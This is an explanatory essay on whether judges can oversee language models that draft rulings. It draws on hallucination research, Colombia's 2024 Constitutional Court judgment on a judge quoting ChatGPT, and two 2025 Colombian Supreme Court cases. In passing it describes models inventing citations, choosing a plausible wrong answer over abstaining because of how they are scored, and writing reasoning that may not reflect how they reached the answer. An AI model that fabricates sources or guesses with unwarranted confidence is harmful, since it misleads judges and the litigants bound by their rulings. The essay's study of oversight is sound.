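# Whether judges can meaningfully oversee language models used in drafting rulings

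## What a judge's signature vouches for, and how a language model drafts a ruling

A ruling is a court's written decision in a case and the reasons for it. Judges have long had clerks and other staff draft rulings for them. Some judges and staff now also use language models, which are programs that developers train on large amounts of text and that write by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on one. Whether a person or a model writes the draft, it has no legal force until a judge approves it. Courts that allow language models rely heavily on the judge reading and signing the draft, but it is not clear what that reading must involve to count as oversight of the model.

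This matters more for judges than for lawyers. If a lawyer cites a court decision that does not exist, the opponent or the judge may catch it. A judge's error binds the parties until somebody notices, objects, and persuades that judge or a higher court to undo it. The ABA Journal quotes Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, as saying, "When judges do it, it becomes the law." That slightly overstates the effect of a trial ruling, which usually binds only the people in the case, but the distinction makes little practical difference to them.

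Errors of this kind are now common in courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations (false content that a language model presents as fact). Of these, 1,264 date from 2026. Many involve lawyers or people representing themselves, but some involve judges' own orders. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real decision for a proposition it does not support, which is harder to spot than a citation to a decision that does not exist.

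### Why courts have to give reasons

A court has to explain its decisions. In Europe this duty follows from the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights gave one of its fullest explanations of the duty's purpose in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had convicted a man over the murder of an honorary minister, answering only "yes" to the trial court's questions about him. The European Court accepted that juries need not give reasons, as long as the accused and the public can understand the verdict in some other way. When professional judges decide a case, it said, that understanding comes primarily from their written reasons.

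The losing side learns from a judge's reasons why it lost, and both sides can see that the judge heard them. The European Court of Human Rights considers that this makes people readier to accept the result. Reasons also make appeals possible. According to that court's *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), they must be good enough for the parties to make effective use of any right of appeal. Giving reasons also disciplines the judge, because she must base the result on objective arguments. If she leans towards one side but cannot write a defensible paragraph in its favour, her view of the case may be wrong.

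A court need not answer every argument, but it must reply specifically and expressly to a point that would decide the case. Silence on such a point can be enough to violate Article 6. In *Gondert v. Germany*, summarised in ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 8/25* (2025), the Strasbourg court found a breach because Germany's Federal Court of Justice had refused, without saying why, to send a question to the European Union's top court.

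Of these cases, *Helle v. Finland* (1997) is probably the closest to that of a judge reviewing a machine's draft. Under *Helle*, an appeal court may adopt a lower court's reasons, but it must in fact have addressed the essential issues and may not simply endorse the lower court's findings "without further ado". So the law already lets judges sign words that somebody else wrote, provided they have addressed the essential issues themselves. The comparison is imperfect because a lower court, unlike a language model, has heard the case and owes the parties reasons of its own. If anything, this difference is a reason to require more of a judge who signs a model's draft. There is a separate dispute over whether reasons that a judge merely approves can be hers at all.

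The Convention binds only European states, and other countries have their own rules on giving reasons. The purposes of giving reasons apply there too, because a tenant in Bogotá or Delhi has the same use for an explanation as one in Helsinki.

### From a case file to a draft

In an eviction case, a clerk might paste the lease, the landlord's notice and both sides' statements into a language model, with an instruction to draft a ruling for the landlord. The software splits the text into words and parts of words. The model then computes how probable each possible next piece is, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the draft is complete. Rulings closely follow a common form (facts, law, application, order), so a model trained on many of them can reproduce that form very well.

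This loop doesn't check sentences against the lease or a law report, and it can produce a ruling for the landlord whether or not the landlord is right. If the clerk had asked for a ruling in the tenant's favour, the model could have produced one just as fluent. The judge therefore loses the warning she would get if she tried to write the reasons for a result herself and couldn't.

Why should the draft contain an invented precedent, a court decision that does not exist? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation. They compare writing with an easier job, sorting. Mix valid statements and random plausible errors half and half, and use the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

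err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is how often the model writes an error, err_sort is how often it sorts a statement wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, which is small after the first stage of training. When wrong statements vastly outnumber valid ones, |V|/|E| is also close to zero, so the model errs in writing at least about twice as often as it would in sorting.

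Sorting works poorly when facts follow no pattern. The paper's example is birthdays. A name does not predict a date, so a model has little basis for getting a birthday right if it appeared only once in the training text, or never. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after that first stage.

Citations have a regular form (names of parties, volume, series, page, court, year), but their numbers, like birthdays, are arbitrary. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example that a model produced: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The volume and page are real, but a different case, about a company called National Gypsum, begins there. Models should make fewer errors when citing statutes, since many texts repeat the same articles, and some evidence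 supports this. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator marked 66.9% of the models' references to precedents as hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of their references to laws.

Developers follow the first stage of training with a second, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain to how models are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so developers who tune models to do well on these tests encourage them to guess.

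Demir's experiment gives a legal example of this. Each question gave the model a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, and asked which of several holdings (the legal points a case decided) the citation stood for. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. The six text-writing models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the results are weak evidence about the best ones. But the tendency to choose a wrong holding over "none of these" is clear, and a judge would see only a holding that sounded close.

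In the tests that *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64.0% against 40.2%, so a hedge is worth noticing, but its absence is little reason to trust an answer.

Newer models have not steadily reduced the rate of false citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter were invented or mismatched in the earliest models, 1.23% in the best release of mid-2024, and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These counts leave out real cases that a model misdescribes. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a judge has more citations to check and is less likely to recognise each one. Stronger models have come out since, and the rate may well have fallen again. But a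 low rate also makes oversight difficult, because a judge who has found fifty sound citations in a row has little reason to check the next.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant documents in a legal database and adds them to the model's input before it writes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. If a user asks when the American Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the system retrieves the record and copies the year, whereas a model without retrieval would have to rely on what it learned in training.

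Yet in tests on more than 200 queries, the commercial legal tools still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Legal search is hard because the passage that most resembles the question may come from the wrong jurisdiction or be out of date. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may misread it. One tool stated the abortion-law test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Another cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

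Those figures are for 2024 products, and beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) rightly warns against reading them as current. The same page reports that in April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. CoCounsel is made by Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research platform Westlaw. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on deliberately hard questions in law, medicine, research and coding. Web search cut the best model's rate of unsupported claims from about 60% to about 30%. Many of the remaining unsupported claims cited a real source for details it does not contain, an error that a hurried reader will miss.

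Human researchers make mistakes too. Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both specialised and general tools beat lawyers on accuracy in legal research, though the three largest research platforms did not take part. So a judge who uses such a tool may be better informed than one who does not, but she must look for a different kind of error. Liu and colleagues note that made-up citations existed before language models but were rare, so the checking habits that judges and clerks learned did not have to guard against them.

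A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached that answer, but it may not be one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that this bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work.

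### Four questions to ask of a sign-off

Whether a judge's sign-off amounted to oversight comes down to four questions. The eviction case can illustrate each of them.

- Could the judge check the draft? Suppose it cites an appeal ruling that a notice two days late still counts. With a database and a quarter of an hour, she can open that ruling and read it. With forty drafts to sign before lunch, she can establish only that the paragraph reads well.
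- Did she form her own view? If she heard both sides and noted that she believed the tenant about the broken heating, she has something to hold the draft against. If she opened the draft first and read there that the tenant "lacks credibility", she goes to the evidence with that phrase in her head.
- Was she able to reject it? On paper a judge nearly always is. But her court may want a written explanation every time she departs from a draft and nothing when she accepts one, or may leave her no hours in which to write a replacement.
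- Can others later see what the model contributed? The tenant appeals, and the file holds only the signed ruling. The appeal judges cannot tell whether the finding on credibility came from the person who watched the tenant testify or from the model.

These questions draw heavily on general work on human oversight, especially that of Sterz and colleagues. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has four things: causal power (she can make a real difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and her options), self-control (she can settle on a course of action and follow it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). They also argue that the first three amount to moral responsibility, but caution against extending this claim to legal responsibility. A judge who signs a ruling, for example,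 is legally answerable for it whether or not she was in a position to know what she was signing.

Checking a draft depends largely on epistemic access, and rejecting it on causal power. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, from options that are real but unattractive. By that standard, a judge who would have to stay until midnight to replace a draft is still free to reject it. This seems too generous for a court with a permanent backlog, where the unattractive option may go unused for years, so an assessment of her power to reject drafts should include the extra work involved. Lacking a real choice may also change how overseers see their own part. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants with a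 meaningful choice. The experiment measured feelings about a drone, so its findings may not apply to judges.

A larger difference is how much it matters that the judge forms her own view. Sterz and colleagues list independent thinking among the things that help oversight. They suggest, for example, showing people the machine's output only after they have made up their minds, because seeing it earlier draws their attention to whatever agrees with it. But they treat oversight as a way to reduce risk, and by that standard an overseer with no view of her own would do little harm if the system's outputs were good enough. A court owes the parties more than a low error rate. If the duty to give reasons exists to make a judge justify the result to herself, a correct ruling that no judge thought through still fails the tenant.

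Traceability also matters more in a court. Sterz and colleagues mention log files and accountability as aids to the overseer, but the tenant and the appeal judges need to be able to examine the process afterwards, from outside.

The four questions presuppose that the judge has good intentions. Sterz and colleagues don't assume this, and they point to a conflict of roles when the person who oversees a system also uses it to get through her own decisions. Every judge who signs a model's draft faces this conflict, because the checking that protects the tenant also slows her progress through her cases.

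## Colombia, 2023–2024: ChatGPT's answers in a ruling on an autistic child

In August 2022, a single mother in Cartagena, Colombia, asked her son's health insurer to stop charging for his therapies. Doctors had diagnosed the boy, then four, with autism spectrum disorder, and he was seeing a psychologist, an occupational therapist and a speech therapist. The insurer charged a fixed fee per appointment and a share of the cost of some services. She also asked it to pay for transport, because the boy often refused to walk. When she got no satisfactory answer, she brought a tutela, a fast court action to protect constitutional rights. Colombia's Constitutional Court later reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, where it gave mother and son the pseudonyms Blanca and Emilio to protect the boy's privacy.

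The insurer replied that autism is not in itself a mental disability, so the rules that exempt people with such disabilities from fees did not cover Emilio. On 7 December 2022 a municipal judge ruled for Blanca. She had stated that she could not afford the fees, and the insurer had not disproved it. The judge ordered the insurer to waive the fees and pay for travel to the therapies for as long as the parents lacked the money. The insurer appealed with the same arguments, and the appeal went to Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge. Juan David Gutiérrez, an academic whom the Constitutional Court later consulted, described the case in Verfassungsblog's *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (2023) as relatively simple and of a kind that Colombian courts decide by the thousand.

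Padilla dismissed the appeal on 30 January 2023 in Juzgado 1º Laboral del Circuito de Cartagena's *Sentencia No. 032* (2023). In the eighth of the ruling's eleven parts, he said he would uphold the first decision, listed the relevant articles of the constitution, and turned to a precedent, judgment T-674 of 2016. In that case, the Constitutional Court had ordered the same insurer to waive fees and provide transport for another autistic boy. The Court held that such fees are lawful in general, but that a judge must lift them when a family cannot pay. Padilla found that the insurer had not shown that Blanca could pay, which was enough to decide the appeal.

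Instead he cited a 2022 law on technology in court proceedings and wrote that he would use artificial intelligence to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted". He put four questions to the free version of ChatGPT and copied the answers into the ruling:

- Is an autistic minor exempt from the fixed fees for his therapies? Yes, ChatGPT answered, under Law 1753 of 2015.
- Should courts grant tutelas in these cases? A court probably would if the fee was harming the child's right to health, though every case is different.
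- Is the fee a barrier to health care? In some cases, especially for poor families, and for this reason Colombian law exempts autistic children.
- Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? Yes, and its decisions are binding.

These exchanges appear between Padilla's conclusion and his formal order. Below them, he wrote that he was adding ChatGPT's text to the grounds of the decision to speed up tutelas. He explained that the purpose was to save time on drafting, "after corroborating the information" that the tool supplied, and not to replace the judge's decision.

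### What ChatGPT got wrong and what it left out

Law 1753 of 2015 is the national development plan for 2014 to 2018 and does not regulate these fees. Law numbers are as arbitrary as case numbers, so the mistake may have come from confusing it with Law 1751 of 2015, Colombia's statute on the right to health. The Corte Constitucional traced the real exemptions to other laws, a decree and several administrative rules, and gave two different lists of them in the same judgment. A judge could not have settled the point from memory, but he could have looked up Law 1753 in a few minutes.

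ChatGPT's answer was also too broad, because it exempted every child with an autism diagnosis. The Court applied narrower rules. One covers disabled people's rehabilitation, and another covers children whose doctor has certified a disability and whose family falls in the poorest groups. The insurer disputed that Emilio's diagnosis counted as a disability, but ChatGPT's answer assumed that it did. Still, the conclusion was close to the case law. Castañeda, de Brigard and colleagues (2023), in a brief to the Constitutional Court for the digital-rights group Fundación Karisma and the organisation El Veinte, cite three judgments for the rule that people with autism do not have to pay.

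ChatGPT did not identify those three judgments, or any other, by name, number or date, so neither the insurer nor an appeal judge could check its answer about the Constitutional Court's decisions. That answer added nothing to T-674 of 2016, which Padilla had found himself and quoted at length.

Padilla wrote that he had corroborated the answers, but the ruling does not show how. The wrong law suggests he either did not look it up or did so carelessly. The first answer also contains "beneficuento", which is not a Spanish word, and nobody removed it before he signed.

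In March 2024 three members of the reporting judge's staff at the Constitutional Court put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT 3.5 again, from separate accounts. One used his exact wording and was told that exemptions vary by country. Another began each question with "I am a labour judge of the Republic of Colombia" and was told that an exemption may depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. The third posed as a law student and was advised to consult Law 1751, among other sources. None of the answers repeated the reference to Law 1753 or identified a judgment.

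The Court concluded that ChatGPT's answers change over time and with the context that a user supplies. That is very likely true, but the exercise is weak evidence for it. The staff ran each version of the questions once and mistakenly left one of the four out of the exact repeat, and ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question on the same day. When the staff asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision, it answered that it could not, and the Court took this as a sign that the tool "knows its limitations". This is an odd inference in a judgment that warns judges not to rely on what ChatGPT writes. A model can produce a sentence about its limits the same way it produced the one about Law 1753.

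### How the Constitutional Court judged the ruling

Colombian judges send their tutela rulings to the Constitutional Court, which selects some for review. The court did not select Padilla's ruling in April 2023, but selected it that June after two of its own judges and the national ombudsman had urged it to. Among other evidence, it heard Padilla under oath and asked universities, public bodies and OpenAI for their views.

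The Court had to decide whether Padilla's use of ChatGPT had breached the right to due process. It questioned whether a judge or a machine had decided the case, because Colombians have a right to the competent judge whom the law designates in advance, and the Court held that this judge must be human. It also questioned whether the decision was properly reasoned or was the product of hallucinations. The Court could have annulled the ruling if it had found a serious enough breach.

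The Court found no breach. In the text of the ruling, Padilla stated his thesis, identified the constitutional articles and the precedent, and resolved the case before turning to ChatGPT. He testified that he had decided by traditional means, with searches of case-law databases, and had used ChatGPT much as one might use a library's index to find a document. The tool had not assessed any evidence. The Court therefore held that the competent judge had done the reasoning himself and that the ruling was fully valid. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the judiciary's governing council, states in its plain-language summary of the judgment that a decision made by an AI without a judge's own assessment is invalid.

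The Court nevertheless found that Padilla had misused the tool. It criticised him on two grounds:

- Transparency. Declaring the use of ChatGPT and copying out the exchange was only a partial account. The Court expects a judge also to explain how the tool works, what its limits are, why he needed it and how he knows how to use it.
- Responsibility. He had put inaccurate law into a ruling. He had also asked a tool with no special knowledge of Colombian law how the case should come out, without giving it any context, and had added arguments that the ruling did not need.

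The Court found no fault with Padilla on privacy, because he had entered no personal details. In its view, a general-purpose tool should at most supply descriptions, such as what autism spectrum disorder is or which sources to consult. It considers questions about how to resolve a case inadmissible, which rules out Padilla's question about whether courts should grant such tutelas.

The Corte Constitucional set twelve criteria for later cases, several of which overlap: transparency, responsibility, privacy, no substitution of human rationality, serious verification, prevention of risks, equality, human control, ethical regulation, good practice, continuous monitoring and suitability. The central one is that AI may not replace the judge in interpreting facts, weighing evidence, giving reasons or deciding the case. It may help with administration, finding case law, and correcting and summarising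 texts. Human control means that people can scrutinise a decision made with AI, through access to information and appeals that human authorities decide.

Some of the Court's requirements are hard to apply. A judge must avoid "black box" systems, whose inner processing nobody can see, and must make sure that the tool was trained on recent data relevant to Colombia. Read literally, these requirements would exclude ChatGPT and every comparable commercial product, since a judge in Cartagena cannot inspect their training data. Yet the same judgment allows judges to use such tools with care. In the longer term, the Court says, the judiciary should work towards a system of its own.

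The Court extended its ruling beyond the parties to all judges who use AI to resolve tutelas, and suggested it as a reference for other proceedings. It also ordered more training for judges and gave the judiciary's council four months to issue guidelines, which the council did in December 2024.

The Court also improved the outcome for Emilio. The municipal judge had limited the transport order to therapies prescribed on one date, and Padilla had upheld it unchanged. Blanca was still paying for trips to the neurologist and for scans, and clinics kept asking her for fees because the insurer had not told them of the exemption. The Court widened the transport order and gave the insurer 48 hours to put the exemption into effect. ChatGPT had nothing to do with the gap that cost the family money, which came from the municipal judge's order and Padilla's decision to uphold it.

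### Can a ruling prove that the judge decided first?

Padilla probably decided the case himself, but the order of his ruling is weak evidence for it, because judges arrange rulings for the reader. His thesis comes before the constitutional articles and the precedent, yet this doesn't suggest that he chose the result before looking at the law. He could likewise have consulted ChatGPT before writing the first ten parts.

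The judge's explanations are not fully consistent either. He wrote that the tool saved drafting time, but adding four questions and answers to a finished argument makes the work longer. According to The American Lawyer's *Colombian Judge Uses AI Tool ChatGPT in Court Ruling* (2023), he told Colombian media that he had used it to speed up and solidify his decision. "Solidify" is ambiguous. If a contrary answer would have made him reconsider, ChatGPT had some part in the decision, even if he had already reached a view. Otherwise, it is unclear why he consulted it.

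Records outside the ruling would be better evidence of whether Padilla decided the case before consulting ChatGPT. ChatGPT keeps a history of conversations, word processors can save earlier versions of a document, and a legal database may log searches. A draft saved before the first question to ChatGPT would come close to proving Padilla's account. The Court based its finding that he decided first on the order of the text and his own testimony. None of its twelve criteria expressly requires judges to keep such records.

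The ruling's text can show whether the judge's reasons support the result without ChatGPT's. Without the passages ChatGPT wrote, Padilla's ruling still contains a precedent with nearly identical facts, a finding that the insurer had not disproved Blanca's poverty, and a conclusion that follows from the two. His questions to ChatGPT mentioned only the fixed fees, so the parts of the ruling on transport and the share of costs cannot have come from its answers. The municipal judge had already reached the same result seven weeks earlier.

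The insurer's main argument was that Emilio's diagnosis did not qualify for an exemption. Padilla's own reasoning did not need to settle this, because under T-674 a family that cannot pay is exempt whatever the diagnosis. The explicit statement that the law exempts autistic children appears only in ChatGPT's text, and it relies on the wrong law. This error does not undo the ruling, since the diagnosis was no longer decisive. But the added text still mattered, because an insurer that wanted to know why its argument had failed could easily have taken the false answer for the reason.

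The Court's reasoning makes most sense as this second kind of test, under which a ruling stands if the judge's reasons are enough by themselves. This reading also explains how the Court could forbid judges to let AI give reasons for a decision and still uphold a ruling whose author had expressly added ChatGPT's text to his grounds. The Court treated that text as unnecessary to the decision. An appeal judge can apply the test using only the ruling, but the test does not show who wrote the remaining reasons.

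### Objections to the ruling, and the case for upholding it

Castañeda and her colleagues asked the Court to confirm the ruling, and called its reasoning adequate and sufficient. But they worried that the case was too easy, because the law was clear and the risks had not materialised. A court that drew general rules from it would probably underestimate those risks. They wanted a public policy on AI in the courts, made with wide participation.

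They did object strongly to Padilla's question about whether courts should grant such tutelas. Unlike a request for background, they argued, this question sought the outcome itself from a system whose workings he could not examine. They linked the question to automation bias, because a judge who asks for the outcome may find it hard to disregard the answer.

The brief also offers an answer to Padilla's comparison with a library, though it doesn't refer to his testimony. It compares using a search engine to consulting several books, where the reader sees the author, publisher and date of each and chooses which to trust. Using a language model is more like asking someone else, who comes back with a single finished answer and no guarantee that it is true. The difference matters for oversight because Padilla could assess T-674 by reading it, whereas ChatGPT's statement about "favourable decisions"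 gave him no source to read. The brief adds that checking every answer properly may take a judge as long as writing the reasons herself, a concern the Court shared.

Others questioned whether judges should use ChatGPT in rulings at all. Mujeres TIC, one of the groups the Corte Constitucional consulted, pointed out that the 2022 law on which Padilla relied allows technology for managing cases but not for supporting decisions. The school of government and law faculty of the Universidad de los Andes advised against using ChatGPT or its main rivals to prepare rulings, because they were unreliable, but preferred guidelines to a ban. Gutiérrez wrote in Verfassungsblog that Colombia needed to discuss its judges' digital literacy.

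Daniel Cortés, a citizen who intervened on Blanca's side, asked the Court to keep the result but strip the ChatGPT passage of legal effect, because its errors had harmed both parties' right to due process. This would have removed a false statement of law from the grounds of a valid ruling without harming Emilio. The Court criticised the passage but made no such order.

There is a good case for the Court's decision not to annul the ruling. Annulment would have put at risk the protection of a child who had won twice, because of a passage that did not affect the result. The Court annuls proceedings only for a breach of due process that is obvious, proven and significant, with real consequences for the decision, and including ChatGPT's surplus answers was not such a breach. Courts also normally review a judge's written reasons, whether or not a clerk drafted them, rather than investigate how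 she reached her view. Finally, Padilla had disclosed his use of ChatGPT when no rule told him how to, and punishing him for it would have taught other judges not to disclose theirs.

### If Padilla had hidden the tool

If the judge had asked ChatGPT the same four questions but rewritten the answers in his own words and worked them into his argument, the reference to Law 1753 would have looked like an ordinary mistake. The ruling would have moved from thesis to law to precedent to conclusion with no visible sign of ChatGPT. Someone going by the order of the text would have thought it more clearly his own work than the ruling he actually signed.

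Without the open use of ChatGPT, the case would probably never have reached the Constitutional Court. It was otherwise one more dispute over medical fees, and the judges who pressed for review did so because of the ChatGPT use. Citing Castañeda and colleagues, the Court noted that such use had come to light only when judges themselves declared it. According to their brief, this is hard to change because software that claims to detect machine-written text cannot do so with certainty, and a judge can defeat it by paraphrasing. They concluded that a ban would be unenforceable and would drive the practice into hiding.

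Under the Court's criteria, a judge who conceals the use of AI breaches her legal duties, because the parties cannot contest what they do not know about. The Court's conclusions do not settle whether concealment alone would make a ruling invalid. The Court urged the judiciary's council to find ways to identify cases in which judges had used AI, but did not say how.

Judges therefore have an incentive to conceal their use of language models. Padilla disclosed his questions and the answers in full, and faced a review of about fourteen months, an examination under oath and a finding that he had not been transparent enough. A judge who concealed the same use would have faced none of this unless somebody found out. The parties in her case would have seen only a signed ruling and had no reason to ask for the drafts or chat history that could show how she reached it.

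## Colombia, 2025: a conviction drafted before the trial ended, and a disputed quotation

In September 2025, a court employee's mistake let a defendant in Cali read a draft of his conviction before his trial had ended. Prosecutors had charged him in January 2023 with sexual offences against a child under 14. The trial opened in September 2024, and the judge was due to hear closing arguments and announce her verdict on 19 September 2025. While preparing for that hearing, the defence found a document in the digital case file that convicted him, sentenced him to 18 years in prison and bore the judge's signature.

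The defence asked the judge to step aside because she had already given an opinion on the case. She refused, and a second Cali judge also rejected the request. The defendant brought a tutela against both judges, which Cali's higher tribunal turned down in October. The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STP21973-2025* (2025) reversed the tribunal's decision on 2 December. The Corte Suprema, Colombia's highest court for ordinary civil and criminal cases, is separate from the Constitutional Court that reviewed Padilla's ruling.

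The judge said a senior clerk had uploaded the file by accident. She said it was a draft in which she was only supposed to enter the parties' closing arguments. She and the second judge had relied on case law under which an opinion disqualifies a judge only if she could not depart from it without contradicting herself. They reasoned that this draft did not bind her in that way because an employee had written it and she had neither reviewed nor changed it. They added that it did not assess the evidence and that only the defence had seen it.

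A tutela against a court decision succeeds only if the decision has one of a short list of serious defects, such as resting on a law that does not exist. The tribunal found none, because in its view both refusals followed the statute and the case law.

The Supreme Court rejected the view that the document was an outline or a conviction from another case with the name changed. The document reproduced and weighed the testimony of the child, the child's sister, the experts and the defence's side, and concluded that the prosecution had proved guilt beyond all doubt. It even recorded the closing arguments and the announcement of the verdict as having taken place, with the date.

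The Court held that the presumption of innocence requires both acquittal and conviction to remain possible until the judge announces a verdict. The defendant had learned that the trial court already considered him guilty before his lawyer could make a closing argument, which made that argument a formality. The draft would also make a reasonable observer doubt the judge's impartiality. The Court went further and inferred that she had actually decided early, although the law presumes that judges are unprejudiced and requires stronger proof to show otherwise.

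The Court cancelled both refusals and gave the case to the next court in line, without annulling the trial. The new judge will therefore decide on testimony that another judge heard. This is a drawback if the verdict depends on whether to believe a witness, but the Court accepted it for the sake of impartiality.

### How much of the Cali ruling depended on AI

The Court mentioned AI only once in explaining why the judge could not stay on the case, in a list of features that showed the document was a draft conviction. It discussed AI again only after it had decided to grant relief.

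The Court then described a passage below the transcript of the child's testimony. The passage thanked somebody for sharing the testimony and introduced a structured analysis of its usefulness for a conviction. The analysis covered the child's credibility, the elements of the offence, corroboration, intimidation and the standard of proof, and ended with an offer to write up the assessment of the evidence for the ruling. The Court inferred from the language, structure and content that a generative AI tool had apparently produced the passage. Nobody had confirmed this, and the Court did not identify the tool, but it is hard to think of another explanation.

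The Court assessed this passage under the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), the guidelines that followed judgment T-323. These allow court staff, with special care, to use AI to help summarise testimony, but forbid using it to assess evidence. A model's summary of what the child said could therefore have been acceptable, but not its opinion on whether to believe the child.

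The Court's only order on technology in judging urges one Cali court to follow guidelines that already bound it, although El Cronista reported that the ruling sets clear limits. The defendant would have won even if a clerk had written the whole draft by hand, because the reasons for removing the judge concern what the draft concluded and when. It is much less clear whether he would have won if the same AI passage had turned up after closing arguments. The Court said such use of AI breaks the guidelines and could even threaten the right to a legally designated judge, but it did not have to decide what would happen to a conviction that relied on it.

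### Is it wrong to draft a ruling early?

Judges and clerks had good reasons to draft rulings while hearings were still under way long before they had language models. This trial had been running for a year, and a judge who writes up each witness's testimony while her memory is fresh will probably describe it better than one who starts after the closing arguments. She can also write up the charges and the history of the case early, because they will not change. A provisional conclusion can help too, because she can test it against the lawyers' arguments. She could even show it to both sides and invite them to challenge it.

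The Supreme Court did not forbid any of this. It found a violation in the combination of three events: the trial court drafted a conviction, the draft was put on file, and the defendant learned of it before the final arguments. The third is an awkward basis for the ruling. If the draft had stayed on the clerk's computer, the defendant would have faced the same risk that the judge had stopped listening, and he would have had no way to complain. His discovery of the draft explains why he lost confidence in the trial court, but it is not evidence of what the judge was thinking. The Supreme Court nevertheless listed it among the circumstances from which it inferred that she had decided early.

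A better objection is that the draft already contained the conviction and the sentence. According to the judge, she had only the closing arguments left to add. She could still have changed the outcome, but the defence uses closing argument to explain how the evidence fits together, and a judge who adds that explanation to a finished conviction may well treat it as something to answer. If the draft had set out the testimony and left the assessment blank, the same clerk could have prepared it on the same day without much harm.

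The judge's explanation also raises a problem that neither Cali court discussed. If she had not reviewed the draft, she had not prejudged the case by approving it, but someone had still chosen conviction over acquittal and arrived at a sentence of 18 years. Perhaps she had told the clerk what she thought, and so had reached at least a provisional decision before the arguments. Otherwise the clerk chose, with some help from a model, and the judge's task would have been to approve or undo someone else's verdict. The Supreme Court did not establish which of these happened, or how her signature came to be on a document she had not reviewed.

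Language models make this old problem worse mainly by making such drafts quick to produce. A clerk who has to write ten pages on a child's credibility has some reason to ask the judge first which way she is leaning. With a model, he can have those pages in a minute, before anyone has decided anything, and a first draft may sway its reader towards its conclusion. He could just as quickly get the best case for acquittal, but nothing in the passages the Court quoted suggests that anybody asked for it, and the analysis was meant from the start to be useful for a conviction.

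### The quotation in Sincelejo

A month before the Cali ruling, the Supreme Court's civil chamber considered a decision for which it could not find support. The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STC17832-2025* (2025), of 5 November, arose from a debt case in the northern city of Sincelejo. Colombian law lets a court end such a case after two years without activity, and this one had been inactive since January 2022. At 9:37 on the morning of 11 July 2024, the creditor asked the court to seize money the debtor earned from the mayor's office. At 3:08 that afternoon, the debtor asked the court to end the case.

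The first judge refused to end the case because the debtor had not shown that she was entitled to make the request herself. On 25 August 2025, Sincelejo's higher tribunal reversed that decision. It reasoned that the creditor's request could not interrupt the two-year period, which had already run out. The debtor's request had arrived before the creditor's, but the tribunal held that this made no difference.

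The tribunal supported this with two quotations that it attributed to Supreme Court rulings. According to the first, attributed to STC13560-2023, a step interrupts the two years if it helps to settle the dispute or enforce the claim. According to the second, attributed to STC4734-2025, a step taken outside the period cannot interrupt it. Only the second quotation supported the tribunal on timing.

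Both rulings are real, came from the same civil chamber, and deal with the rule on inactive cases. The chamber looked them up and concluded that the quoted paragraphs did not exist, and that it had not reached the tribunal's conclusions in either ruling. The nearest passage in the 2023 ruling says that a step "of any nature" can interrupt the period, provided that it moves the case forward in the way described. The chamber reported no passage in STC4734-2025 resembling the tribunal's quotation.

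The two quotations may have different origins. The genuine passage in the 2023 ruling attributes part of its wording to the chamber's earlier statements, so the tribunal could have quoted a real sentence from an earlier decision under the wrong number. The passage attributed to STC4734-2025 is harder to excuse because it fits the definition of an invented precedent, in which a real ruling number is attached to words that the ruling does not contain.

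The chamber neither found nor expressly inferred that a language model had written the disputed quotation. In its reply to the tutela, the tribunal defended its decision as lawful, and the ruling records no admission that anybody used AI. The chamber did quote T-323 on judges who fail to notice hallucinations, which suggests that it had the possibility in mind, but it added that the duty to verify sources applies in every context, with or without AI. The law firm Castillo Grau Abogados, in *A Historic Turning Point* (2025), presented the ruling as a warning about unverified AI use. This fairly describes the passages from T-323, but it could easily suggest that the chamber had traced the quotation to a language model.

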